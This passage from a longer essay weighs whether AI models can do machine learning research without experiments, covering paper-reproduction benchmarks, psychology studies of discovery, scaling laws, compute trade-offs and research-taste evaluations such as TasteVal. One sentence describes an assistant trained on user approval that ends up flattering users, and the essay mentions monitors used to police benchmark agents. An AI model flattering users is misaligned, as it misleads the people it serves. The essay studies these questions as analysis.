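Papers were easier to reproduce if they were readable, specified their hyperparameters, had fewer equations per page and didn't need much computing power. Releasing code made no clear difference, perhaps because Raff never used it. Raff emailed authors with questions and reproduced most of the papers whose authors replied, but almost none of the others. This looks like relational knowledge again, since a short message often supplied it. But the authors who replied may also have been more careful, which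 could explain part of the difference.

Raff was an experienced researcher who could guess many missing details, so his success rate does not measure what a novice could do. It also predates most of today's work on large language models.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) turned the same idea into a test for AI agents, using 20 papers from ICML 2024, another leading conference. An agent receives a paper and has to write all the code, run the experiments and match the results without looking at the authors' code. The evaluators then run the agent's code on a fresh machine, and an AI judge grades it against requirements that the papers' authors helped to write. The benchmark has 8,316 requirements in all, covering whether the code looks right, whether it ran and whether the results match. The score is the weighted share of requirements met.

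Along with each paper, the researchers gave the agents clarifications from its authors, because the text left too much unclear.

The best agent in the main test, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. For comparison, the researchers recruited eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were studying for one. Three of them independently attempted each of four papers, and the researchers counted the best attempt. On the three papers with complete data, the people scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6%. The model led in the first hours but soon stopped improving, and the people overtook it after about a day.

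Even trained researchers with the authors' clarifications thus fell well short of a full reproduction. They may have run out of time, since Starace and colleagues estimated that each paper would take an expert at least several days, and the human score was still rising when the trial ended.

Models have improved a lot since then, but the newest scores come from an easier version of the test, which grades the code without running the experiments. On that version, o1 scored 43.4% in 2025. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team reported 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These scores can't be compared with the human score of 41.4%, which also covered running the experiments and matching the results. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) found no later results for the full test.

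The high PaperBench scores are striking because the papers omit so many of the required details. Liu and colleagues checked 8,921 PaperBench requirements against the text of the 23 papers they cover. The text fully specified only 45.4% of the requirements, and only 37.3% of those about code. Liu and colleagues call the missing details tacit knowledge, and about a quarter of them are hyperparameters. Yet the best models now write code that satisfies around 90% of the code requirements by weight, so they must get many of the details from somewhere other than the paper.

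Models presumably get some of the missing detail from the authors' clarifications. They may supply some through good inference or familiarity with common practice. If a paper omits the optimizer's settings, for example, a model that has seen thousands of training scripts can make a sensible guess. But some of the detail could be memorized, since the authors' code for most of these papers has been online since 2024, and Starace and colleagues warned that later models might have learned it in training. The scores therefore show that models can fill the gaps, but not how they do it.

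Newer papers reduce this problem. Salunkhe and colleagues gave agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, one result to reproduce from each, and enough GPU time. The best agent for each group of papers reproduced 41% of the results when the papers came with code, data and a trained model, 27% when there was no trained model, and 15% when there was no code. None of the four models tested came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so stronger models would probably do better. Papers with and without code may also differ in other ways, so missing information may not explain the whole drop.

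The agents' mistakes suggest that much of their failure did not come from a lack of tacit knowledge. In nearly half of the 132 attempts without code, the main failure was that the agent ran the wrong experiment or wrote the method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method tested the rebuilt part against a figure in the paper before using much GPU time. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of the compute available to them.

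Another 76 of the 400 attempts across all the groups followed the method faithfully but missed the published result. Nobody had reproduced those papers by hand on the same machines, so the cause could have been the agent, random variation or the paper itself. Stronger models also do much better at partial reproduction than at full reproduction. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which covers other sciences, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the available credit on 93 tasks but passed the threshold for a full reproduction on only 13.

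The problem largely disappears when agents have working code. The best score on the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, in which agents rerun researchers' released code, rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that the benchmark's maintainers then declared it solved.

Practice at filling gaps seems to help too. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model specifically to replicate papers, with coding agents as its tools. It beat two leading general models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on replication tasks it had not seen in training, although the general models had presumably read many machine learning papers. The result suggests that replication is partly a skill that improves with practice, and it is better evidence for step 5 than for step 3.

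### A reader of everything, and the frontier

A language model has been trained on close to every paper, codebase, logbook and forum argument in machine learning, and there is a good case that such a model could recover most of the field's tacit knowledge. The details missing from a paper are often brief enough to fit in an email. One paper may omit the right batch size, but a hundred codebases contain typical values. Engstrom's team worked out from code why PPO succeeds, and Raff reproduced most of the papers he tried without using their code.

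This reader would still know least about the newest work. Laser builders got an article with part numbers only after several laboratories had solved the problem. Companies training the largest models may publish their methods late or never, and few outsiders can afford to repeat a run of that size to find out what went wrong. A researcher who wants to improve on the best current model needs to know these newest methods. On that view, unwritten knowledge might be a small fraction of what researchers know and still determine who does good work.

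Secret knowledge can give only a short advantage, however. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, but it did not explain the training in detail. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a method that gave comparable results and described two approaches that had failed. DeepSeek's staff were already skilled and could study o1's behaviour, so they did not succeed by reasoning without experience.

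Step 3 is true as worded, because the documents are incomplete. But the argument works only if the missing knowledge is both necessary and impractical to recover. In most cases where people have found out what was missing, though, it could be stated, and colleagues or further experiments could supply it. An able newcomer to a well-run laboratory can ask colleagues, and an outsider working on small models can run the experiments. The step is strongest against an outsider who wants to do frontier work on very large models and has neither the colleagues nor the GPUs. Even then, it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from lacking knowledge rather than GPUs.

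## Why experiments and feedback matter

Step 2 of the insufficiency argument is that the knowledge needed for good machine learning research cannot be deduced and must come from experiments. Reliably predicting from first principles which changes would help a large model would refute this, but nobody is known to have done so. Even so, a good reasoner might need far fewer experiments than a poor one. Psychologists have studied how reasoning and experiments each contribute to discovery.

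### Two searches

In *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988), David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar described discovery as two searches, one for a hypothesis that might be right and one for an experiment whose result would tell competing hypotheses apart. Each search helps the other, because a hypothesis suggests what to test and an unexpected result suggests a new hypothesis.

Their evidence came from an experiment with BigTrak, a robot tank with a keypad. Pressing "forward" and then 5 moves it about five feet, and pressing "fire" and then 2 fires its cannon twice. Twenty university students, all with some programming experience, learned every key except one marked RPT, for "repeat". They then had up to 45 minutes to find out what RPT did with the number typed after it.

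*Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes* (Dunbar and Klahr, 1988) describes 20 students trying to work out what a device's RPT key did by running programs. Seventeen first assumed that the number after RPT was a count, as it was for the other keys, so that RPT 3 would repeat something three times. It actually repeats the last three instructions once. None of the students started with the right kind of explanation, but 19 found the rule, after about 20 minutes on average. The students ran about 18 programs each, 15 of which used the RPT key.

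Many of the programs the students could have run would have ruled out almost none of their explanations. For example, a single instruction followed by RPT 1 makes BigTrak carry out that instruction twice, which fits almost every explanation they considered. Telling BigTrak to move forward, fire, turn right and then RPT 2 is much more informative. If the 2 were the number of repetitions, BigTrak would repeat the turn or the whole program twice. It actually fires and turns once more, which only the true rule predicts among the explanations that students commonly proposed.

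Dunbar and Klahr classed thirteen of the students as "Experimenters" and the other seven as "Theorists". The Experimenters got the right kind of explanation from the result of a program like this one, usually after they had stopped stating hypotheses and were just varying the numbers. The Theorists relied more on reasoning. They had seen BigTrak repeat one instruction in some programs and the whole program in others, and inferred that the number must control how much of the program it repeats.

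In a second study, ten other students had to list every way the key might work before trying it. They thought of about four ways each, and five of the ten included the true rule. So thinking alone could produce the right answer, but only as one guess among several. All ten then found the rule after an average of 5.7 experiments, compared with about 15 in the first study. Listing the possibilities first seems to have cut the number of experiments by more than half. However, the groups were small, and the experimenters had told the second group that other people had proposed a wide variety of ideas, which hinted that the obvious guess might be wrong.

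Experiments were not much use without good reasoning either. Dunbar and Klahr gave the first task to 22 children who had each had 45 hours of programming lessons. Only two found the rule, but 14 said they were certain they had found it. The children tended to stick with the idea that the number was a count, and did not check whether a new idea fitted the results they already had.

Adults make some of the same mistakes. Dunbar and Klahr cite a study by Tschirgi in which people who got a good result tended to keep its supposed cause and change everything else, and adults did this as often as children. A researcher who is pleased with a new learning rate schedule could easily keep it, adjust other settings, and never find out whether the schedule caused the good result.

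### What theory leaves open

BigTrak gives a definite result in seconds, while training runs are slow and noisy. In the running example, a new schedule has beaten the old one on a 100-million-parameter model, and the laboratory is about to train a 1-billion-parameter model using a hundred times the computation.

A theorist could explain why the new schedule might help, but the best schedule depends partly on how sharply the loss changes as the parameters move and how much the measured errors vary from one batch of text to the next. Both depend on the data and the model and change during training, so someone has to measure them in real runs. The two schedules may also differ by only a hundredth in final loss, and theories of training are rarely precise enough to predict so small a difference.

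Scaling laws partly fill the gap. A scaling law is an equation that researchers fit to the results of small runs and then use to predict a large one. A common form is

*L* = *E* + *aC*^(−*b*)

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computation used, *E* is the loss that no amount of computation would remove, and *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the small runs. Each tenfold increase in computation then removes the same fraction of the avoidable loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text.

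Such forecasts work best when only the size of the run changes. Comparing two schedules is harder because the researcher must predict a small gap between two curves. Suppose the new schedule lowers the loss by 0.040 at 25 million parameters, 0.030 at 50 million and 0.0225 at 100 million. The gain shrinks by a quarter with each doubling, and if that continues it will be about 0.009 at 1 billion. But a straight line, with the gain falling by the same amount at each doubling, passes within 0.001 of all three measurements and predicts that the new schedule will raise the loss by 0.007 at 1 billion. Identical runs can differ by about 0.003, so the researcher cannot tell from these data which forecast is right.

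A test at 300 million parameters might not settle the matter either, because the forecast gains at that size, 0.014 and 0.008, are so close that the researcher would probably have to repeat the comparison. Each run would use 9% as much computation as the large one.

Small runs can also hide the value of a good method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. The large run in the example is close to 10²⁰, so its researcher would see little reason to use the method. Davidson adds that some methods hurt performance at small scale but improve it at larger scale. Researchers would discard these methods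 if they followed Hugging Face's rule that they can confidently drop a change that hurts a small model.

So step 2 is correct that researchers cannot work out from theory alone what will help a large model. But a reasoner can use experiments run by others, and a few small ones can support deductions about a much larger run. The main thing a strong reasoner lacks without experiments is a way to tell which of several plausible forecasts is true.

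### When to trust an experienced researcher's judgement

A veteran might look at the small runs and have a feeling about whether the schedule will work. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent several years trying to agree on when to trust such feelings. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of only one plan and found that it worked. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure of his assessments, but they were almost worthless as predictions.

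Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, like a chess master's memory for familiar patterns. Intuition can therefore be trusted only if the environment is regular enough that some signs reliably go with some outcomes, and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs.

Nurses who care for sick newborns met both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did, though at first they could not explain how. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition, a regular environment, and Philip Tetlock found that experts who made such forecasts did no better than people who read newspapers. A regular environment can still involve luck. Good poker players lose many hands, but skill reliably improves their chances.

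Tuning small models meets the conditions for developing reliable intuition fairly well. Each of SmolLM3's many ablations gave clear numbers within a couple of days, so people who do this for a year should develop a good sense of which learning rates are too high. They should be more careful about judging by feel whether a result is due to chance. Kahneman and Amos Tversky once asked expert statisticians, including two textbook writers, how many participants various psychology experiments needed. The experts went wrong when they relied on intuition, even though they knew the relevant rules. Researchers deciding whether one good run proves anything are in much the same position, so it is safer for them to calculate than to rely on intuition.

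It is much harder to learn from experience how to choose the recipe for a frontier run, one that trains a model as capable as any in existence. Such runs take months, so a researcher may see only a few in a career. If a laboratory tries a new schedule and the model turns out well, nobody knows whether the schedule helped, because the laboratory made many other changes at the same time and is unlikely to train the same huge model again with the old schedule. By the next run, the data and hardware have probably changed too.

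Keeping a large training run going is probably easier to learn than designing one. Each time Meta's staff restarted the training of OPT-175B, they could watch whether the loss began to fall again. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict temperature better than hail. People can fail to notice where their skill ends. A researcher who has been right about a hundred small models may feel just as sure about a very large one, but that confidence is weak evidence of accuracy.

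Feedback can even teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed good at predicting which patients would get typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing between patients, and so spread the disease and made the predictions come true. A laboratory that rewards its staff for improving small models may have a milder version of this problem. The staff get fast, clear feedback, but if the gains disappear in larger models, they are learning to find improvements that the laboratory cannot use.

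When the available evidence predicts an outcome only weakly, a simple formula often beats an expert because it is more consistent. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas did better than human judges in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. A scaling law may likewise predict the result of a large training run better than an experienced researcher's intuition, at least when the run resembles those used to fit the law. If so, long experience helps less with decisions about frontier-scale runs than with decisions about small ones. An able newcomer with good measurements might do nearly as well as the experienced researcher, but both would need the measurements.

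### Whether more thinking can replace compute

Laboratories have a limited amount of experimental compute, the computing power available for running experiments. If better thinking can make up for a shortage of it, a superb reasoner could do excellent research with a small cluster. Economists have a standard way to describe this kind of trade-off:

*Y* = (0.5*K*^*r* + 0.5*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*)

Here *Y* is research output, *K* is experimental compute, *L* is the amount of thinking, and *r* determines how well compute and thinking can replace each other. When *K* and *L* are both 1, output is 1. In the table, compute stays at 1 while thinking increases.

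| Thinking (*L*) | Output when *r* = −1 | Output when *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 266 |

When *r* is −1, a hundred times as much thinking only about doubles output. The sum in brackets is 0.5 + 0.5/100, or 0.505, and raising it to the power of −1 gives 1.98. Output can never exceed 2, however large *L* becomes, because the compute term stays at 0.5. The researchers have plenty of ideas but have to wait for GPUs. When *r* is 0.5, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 × 10, or 5.5, and its square is about 30. Here the researchers keep finding ways to answer their questions with less compute.

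Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − *r*), which is 0.5 in the first case and 2 in the second. Thinking and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, so that each is of limited use without more of the other. Economists can estimate σ from companies' spending. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will raise its compute per employee by σ%.

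Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and their two models gave opposite results. The baseline model put σ at 2.58, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.6. At that value, a hundred times as much thinking would raise output about 35-fold in the formula above. The second model put σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from 0, and when σ is 0, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

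The two models define compute differently. In the baseline, compute means raw computation, which became much cheaper relative to wages over the period. Companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of total cost, as they would if compute could replace people. In the second model, compute means the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI model. Those experiments became more expensive because the largest AI models grew faster than computation became cheaper. If computation costs a tenth as much but the largest AI model needs a hundred times more of it, a full-size test costs ten times as much. By this measure, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on something whose price was rising faster than wages, which suggests that they could not do without it.

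Neither estimate is secure. The sample had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training every year, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024. The number of near-full-size experiments therefore never changes in their data, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. When they calculated compute prices another way, the baseline estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make thinking and compute weak complements.

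The data also treat all employees as equally good, so they can help show whether more people can replace compute, but not whether better reasoners can. They also end in 2024, before AI models did much of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR has since found Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as before, with no sign of a bottleneck.

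How much researchers can learn from a given amount of compute depends partly on how small an experiment can be and still give a reliable answer. If they can trust tests a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand with the compute needed for one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu assume that this minimum size is fixed, but a better reasoner might design tests that stay informative at smaller sizes, or see from existing results that a test is unnecessary, as the students who thought before using BigTrak did. If one researcher can settle the schedule question with tests a hundredth of the full size, and a colleague needs the same number of tests at a tenth, the first has a compute multiplier of 10 on that question. Better reasoning could therefore substitute for compute up to a point, but small tests would miss methods that help only at large scale.

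### Is progress in machine learning easy to check?

By late 2026 AI models had proved many important results in mathematics, where a computer can check each proof. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that machine learning research is next. Working through a long list of conjectures has limited value to mathematicians, who prove theorems partly to understand mathematics better. But AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, so testing many methods could be enormously useful to them, even if nobody learns why the good ones work.

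Patel also thinks that much progress comes from persistence and from combining known ideas, which AI models do well. One example is the transformer. Researchers already knew about one of its main ingredients, a method called attention, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. The example is less clear than it looks, because many able people had the ingredients and did not combine them, and the right combination is much easier to pick out afterwards.

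Cindy Wu objected on X that "climbing a metric involves defining it." She argued that researchers have to turn vague aims into scores that a model cannot exploit. A company that wants a helpful assistant, for example, might reward answers that users like and end up with an assistant that flatters them. Wu considers defining such scores most of the work of building general AI, and says that Patel skips the hard part by assuming AI will automate the data. Psychologists have made a related point about science in general. The BigTrak studies described searches for hypotheses and experiments, and *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) added searches for ways of representing the data and for kinds of experiment.

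Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist. One is a model's loss on text held back from its training. Others include how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel adds that improvements in learning methods tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also works well for predicting text and generating images. Companies first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and those models are now useful in many fields.

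Patel describes a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because people found better ways to filter text and to generate it artificially. Machine learning researchers can do that work without being experts in other fields.

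This answer works well for pretraining but less well for later stages. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. For that stage, somebody has to build the tasks and decide how to score them, which is the work Wu has in mind. Even in pretraining, loss can fall despite a problem, as it did with SmolLM3, whose bug went unnoticed until the team looked at benchmark scores. Benchmarks are also checkable measures, so the episode supports Patel's claim that such measures exist, but the team had to know not to rely on loss alone.

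Patel's broader measures would cover later training, but they are hard to use in everyday research. Small test models would probably fail at every unfamiliar game and open problem, so their scores would not show which of two methods was better. New games also stop being a fair test once a company has trained its models on thousands of similar games.

Machine learning also differs from mathematics in how much computation it takes to check a result. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language with little computation. A claim that a schedule works at a billion parameters is just as checkable in principle, but checking it means training the model. If a verifiable task is one whose result can be checked quickly and reliably, small-scale tuning qualifies but frontier training mostly does not. Patel's comparison with mathematics therefore works best where small runs predict large ones.

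Toby Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (2026), argues that deciding what to ask is another difficulty. There are more possible one-line mathematical statements than particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would never reach the important ones by going through them all. Ord points out that most of the information in a theorem is already in the question. If specifying a theorem takes 200 yes-or-no choices, 199 of them go into stating the question and only the last comes from the proof.

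Ord finds little evidence either way on whether AI models can ask good questions. Nobody has a good benchmark for this skill or a reliable automatic reward for training it. The essay is about mathematics, but Ord compares choosing a question to choosing a hypothesis in science, where experiments can eliminate bad ideas but do not explain how scientists find ideas worth testing.

Patel answers that AI models solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, without this ability. But people had chosen that problem and stated it precisely, so the result shows how much a model can do once it has a good question. Machine learning researchers have an advantage over Ord's mathematicians because their main question, how to get a better model for the same computation, stays much the same from year to year, and a company can eventually score a proposed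 method by how much it helped. That score could serve as the kind of reward Ord says is missing. It would arrive quickly for ideas that work in small models. For ideas that matter only at the frontier, it might take months and cost as much as a large training run, so a company could afford to test very few of them and would need to choose well.

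## Research taste

Research taste is judgement about which problems to pursue, which experiments to run and how to interpret their results. A laboratory that can test only a few ideas at full scale needs it to pick good ones. Of everything a machine learning researcher needs, taste seems the least likely to come from reasoning alone, because researchers often can't explain how they know that an idea is promising.

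The learning rate example involves all three parts of taste. The researcher first has to decide that schedules are worth studying when the same GPUs could be used for filtering training data. Once the new schedule does well on a small model, the researcher has to choose the next experiment, perhaps a comparison at 300 million parameters or a few more repeats at 100 million. If the new schedule then wins by 0.005, the researcher has to decide whether to believe the result. Wei uses "research taste" only for choosing problems, so Wei and someone using the broader definition could see the same results and disagree about whether AI models have taste.

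### Why taste is slow to learn

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks and mentors new researchers, compares learning taste to training a network, which needs many examples, though a researcher gets few. The result of a small experiment arrives within hours or days, but it can take months to find out whether a project was worth starting. A researcher who runs three small experiments a week and starts two projects a year might learn from about 150 experimental results in that year, but from only two project outcomes, both affected by luck. Nanda therefore expects people to become good at designing experiments long before choosing projects, which fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition.

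Nanda thinks talent is important but that people mostly learn taste, and that they can learn it faster by getting more from each example. They can write down what they expect before an experiment and afterwards work out why they were wrong, or guess a mentor's answer before asking for it. Papers supply further examples, though mostly of ideas that worked. A strong reasoner should be good at all of this. The account therefore supports step 5 of the insufficiency argument as far as feedback is concerned, but it is also consistent with some people needing much less practice than others. Nanda also finds that taste often carries over badly from other fields, which supports step 4, though only with the observations of one experienced mentor.

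Taste also goes out of date, because it consists largely of generalisations from past experiments, and new experiments resemble the old ones less as the field changes. Suppose a researcher learns ten useful lessons a year. If 5% of the accumulated lessons stop applying each year, someone with ten years' experience has about 80 that still hold, while someone with three years' experience has about 29. If 20% stop applying each year, the numbers are about 45 and 24, and no amount of experience will bring the total above 50. Faster change therefore helps newcomers catch up. It also makes past reading go out of date sooner, which matters for an AI model whose training data ends on a certain date.

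Nobody has measured this rate for machine learning, and it probably differs between lessons. The habit of repeating noisy runs should stay useful for decades, but a feel for the best learning rate may not carry over to a new optimizer.

### Separating judgement from programming

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether AI models can design experiments and interpret the results as well as human experts. A model with good ideas but buggy code would do badly if it had to write its own code, so *TasteVal* splits the work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. The Coder, which is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the numbers. Two AI monitors check that the Researcher does not leave research decisions to the Coder and that the Coder's reports contain no advice.

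The eight tasks include selecting training text, pretraining language models, modelling human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that future models cannot train on them. For example, in a task that they designed but did not use, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss across the languages, weighted equally.

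The pool contains about 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but 12 million of Zulu. Giving each language an equal share would require using the Zulu text between four and five times. The Researcher has to judge how much repetition helps before it starts to hurt, and whether the first experiments should address that question or spam removal.

Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computation on a single Nvidia H100 GPU and last up to 120 hours overall. The Researcher could run only one experiment at a time, and thinking between experiments did not count towards the 40 hours.

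For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, using the same Coder and budgets, and they were not allowed AI help with designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt on each task became the expert baseline. The 20 AI models, released between 2023 and 2026, made six attempts each.

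Dividing the work does not seem to have hurt the models' performance. Opus 4.8 did about as well alone as when it instructed a second copy of itself.

### The compute multiplier

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the GPU time the expert baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the GPU time the model needs to reach it. Two attempts rarely finish with equal scores, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower final score.

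Suppose the best expert finishes a task after 40 GPU-hours, and a model reaches the expert's final score after 20. The model's compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. A weaker model might use all 40 GPU-hours and only reach the score the expert had after 10, which gives 10/40, or 0.25. The overall figure is the geometric mean across tasks, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

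The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Three others averaged above 1 in the standard set-up (Fable 5.1 at 1.72, GPT-6 Astra at 1.60 and Opus 5.0 at 1.29), but their intervals include values below 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary greatly between them. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07.

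The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models because it compares their average attempt with the best of several experts. A typical expert would score below 1. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including GPU time, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

The experiments ran one after another, so a multiplier of 2 means that the model finished in half the time on the same machine, not that it could manage with half as many GPUs. A large cluster lets a researcher run many experiments at once, but the researcher can't use the result of one to design the others. Someone who is good at learning from each result in turn might therefore gain less from such a cluster.

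### Why progress looks faster in GPU time than in scores

Between 2023 and December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every 3 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also calculated a performance multiplier, which compares only final scores, regardless of how long a model took. On this scale, a deliberately weak submission gets 0, the expert baseline gets 1, and Opus 5.5 scored 1.14. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no statistically significant change of pace.

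Both trends can be right because improvements become harder to find as an attempt goes on. For example, if each doubling of GPU time adds 0.15 to an expert's score, an expert who scores 0.70 after 10 hours will score 0.85 after 20 and 1.00 after 40. A model that takes 40 hours to reach 0.70 has needed four times as long as the expert, so its compute multiplier is 0.25. A later model that always stays 0.15 ahead of the expert will reach 1.00 in 20 hours, half the expert's time, so its compute multiplier is 2. It will finish at 1.15. The final score has risen by less than two thirds, but the compute multiplier is eight times as high.

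The invented curve is close to what happened. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a performance multiplier of 0.70 and a compute multiplier of 0.28. Less than a year later, Opus 5.5 had multipliers of 1.14 and 2.30.

The same curve accounts for much of the speed-up. Each extra 0.15 of final score doubles the compute multiplier, wherever the model starts. A score that doubles at a steady rate rises by more with each doubling. Going from 0.25 to 0.5 adds 0.25, or 1.7 doublings of the compute multiplier. Going from 0.5 to 1 takes just as long but adds 0.5, or 3.3 doublings. The compute multiplier's doubling time would therefore fall from about nine months to a little over four, even though the trend in final scores had not changed.

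The measured change was sharper than that, possibly in part because newer models make better use of a long budget. Only 21% of GPT-5's attempts produced a better submission after the thirtieth hour, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Older models such as o1 tended to tune the settings of their first working solution and get little further. This hurts the compute multiplier badly, because a model that finishes behind the expert is counted as using all 40 hours even if it stopped improving after five.

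The method of comparison is a less likely cause of the speed-up. A model far below or above the experts is hard to compare with them directly, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Opus 5.0, then converted the results into expert units. They found a similar speed-up when they compared every model with the experts directly.

The compute multiplier is the more useful number for a company short of GPUs, since it shows how much GPU time better judgement can save. But it is weak evidence that models suddenly acquired research taste in December 2025, because a steady improvement in results would also look sudden when measured in hours on a flattening curve.

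### Optimising a given metric

Every task in TasteVal comes with a fast, reliable score to improve, and Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that this may make the models look more capable than they are. Researchers at the frontier usually have to decide for themselves what to measure, and Cindy Wu considers that decision most of the work. If that is right, a model could outscore the experts on TasteVal and still be a poor researcher.

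Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this by withholding the scoring method on four tasks. They told the models only that their work would be scored on hidden data. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores visible, and their results would probably have fallen too without them.

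Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data for testing, which often predicted the hidden score poorly. Models can therefore decide what to measure to some extent, and the newer one did it better, although somebody else had chosen the problem.

The models' solutions were also not very original. Another AI model compared 540 of their final submissions with the published literature and found no new components. The better attempts mostly combined published techniques. The human experts did the same: 20% of their submissions followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% modified one. Either these tasks don't require new ideas or 40 GPU-hours is too short a time to develop them, so the test is weak evidence about who would have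 better ideas over a year.

The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest of them began by measuring how much identical runs differed, and later ignored any one-off improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment from a different random starting point. In the learning rate example, a model that skips this check might adopt the new schedule because of one lucky run. This mistake does little harm in TasteVal, where scoring has little noise and another experiment can soon correct it, but it would matter far more before a large training run.

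### Judging research proposals

A researcher choosing a project has to judge it before seeing any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgment with proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

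Before discussion, two experts preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others had misread a proposal. After discussion, agreement was 68% among the judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about. For the final test, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, which left 92 pairs with a fairly clear favourite.

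They estimated that another experienced researcher would pick the original judge's favourite 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they compared a score for each from researchers who had not discussed that proposal with the original judge. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, that researcher agreed with the original judge 83% of the time.

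The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, picked the favourite 60% of the time. Nearly all the others, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored within the range that guessing would produce.

Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question it was written for, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so its overall score may understate its ability to recognize good research.

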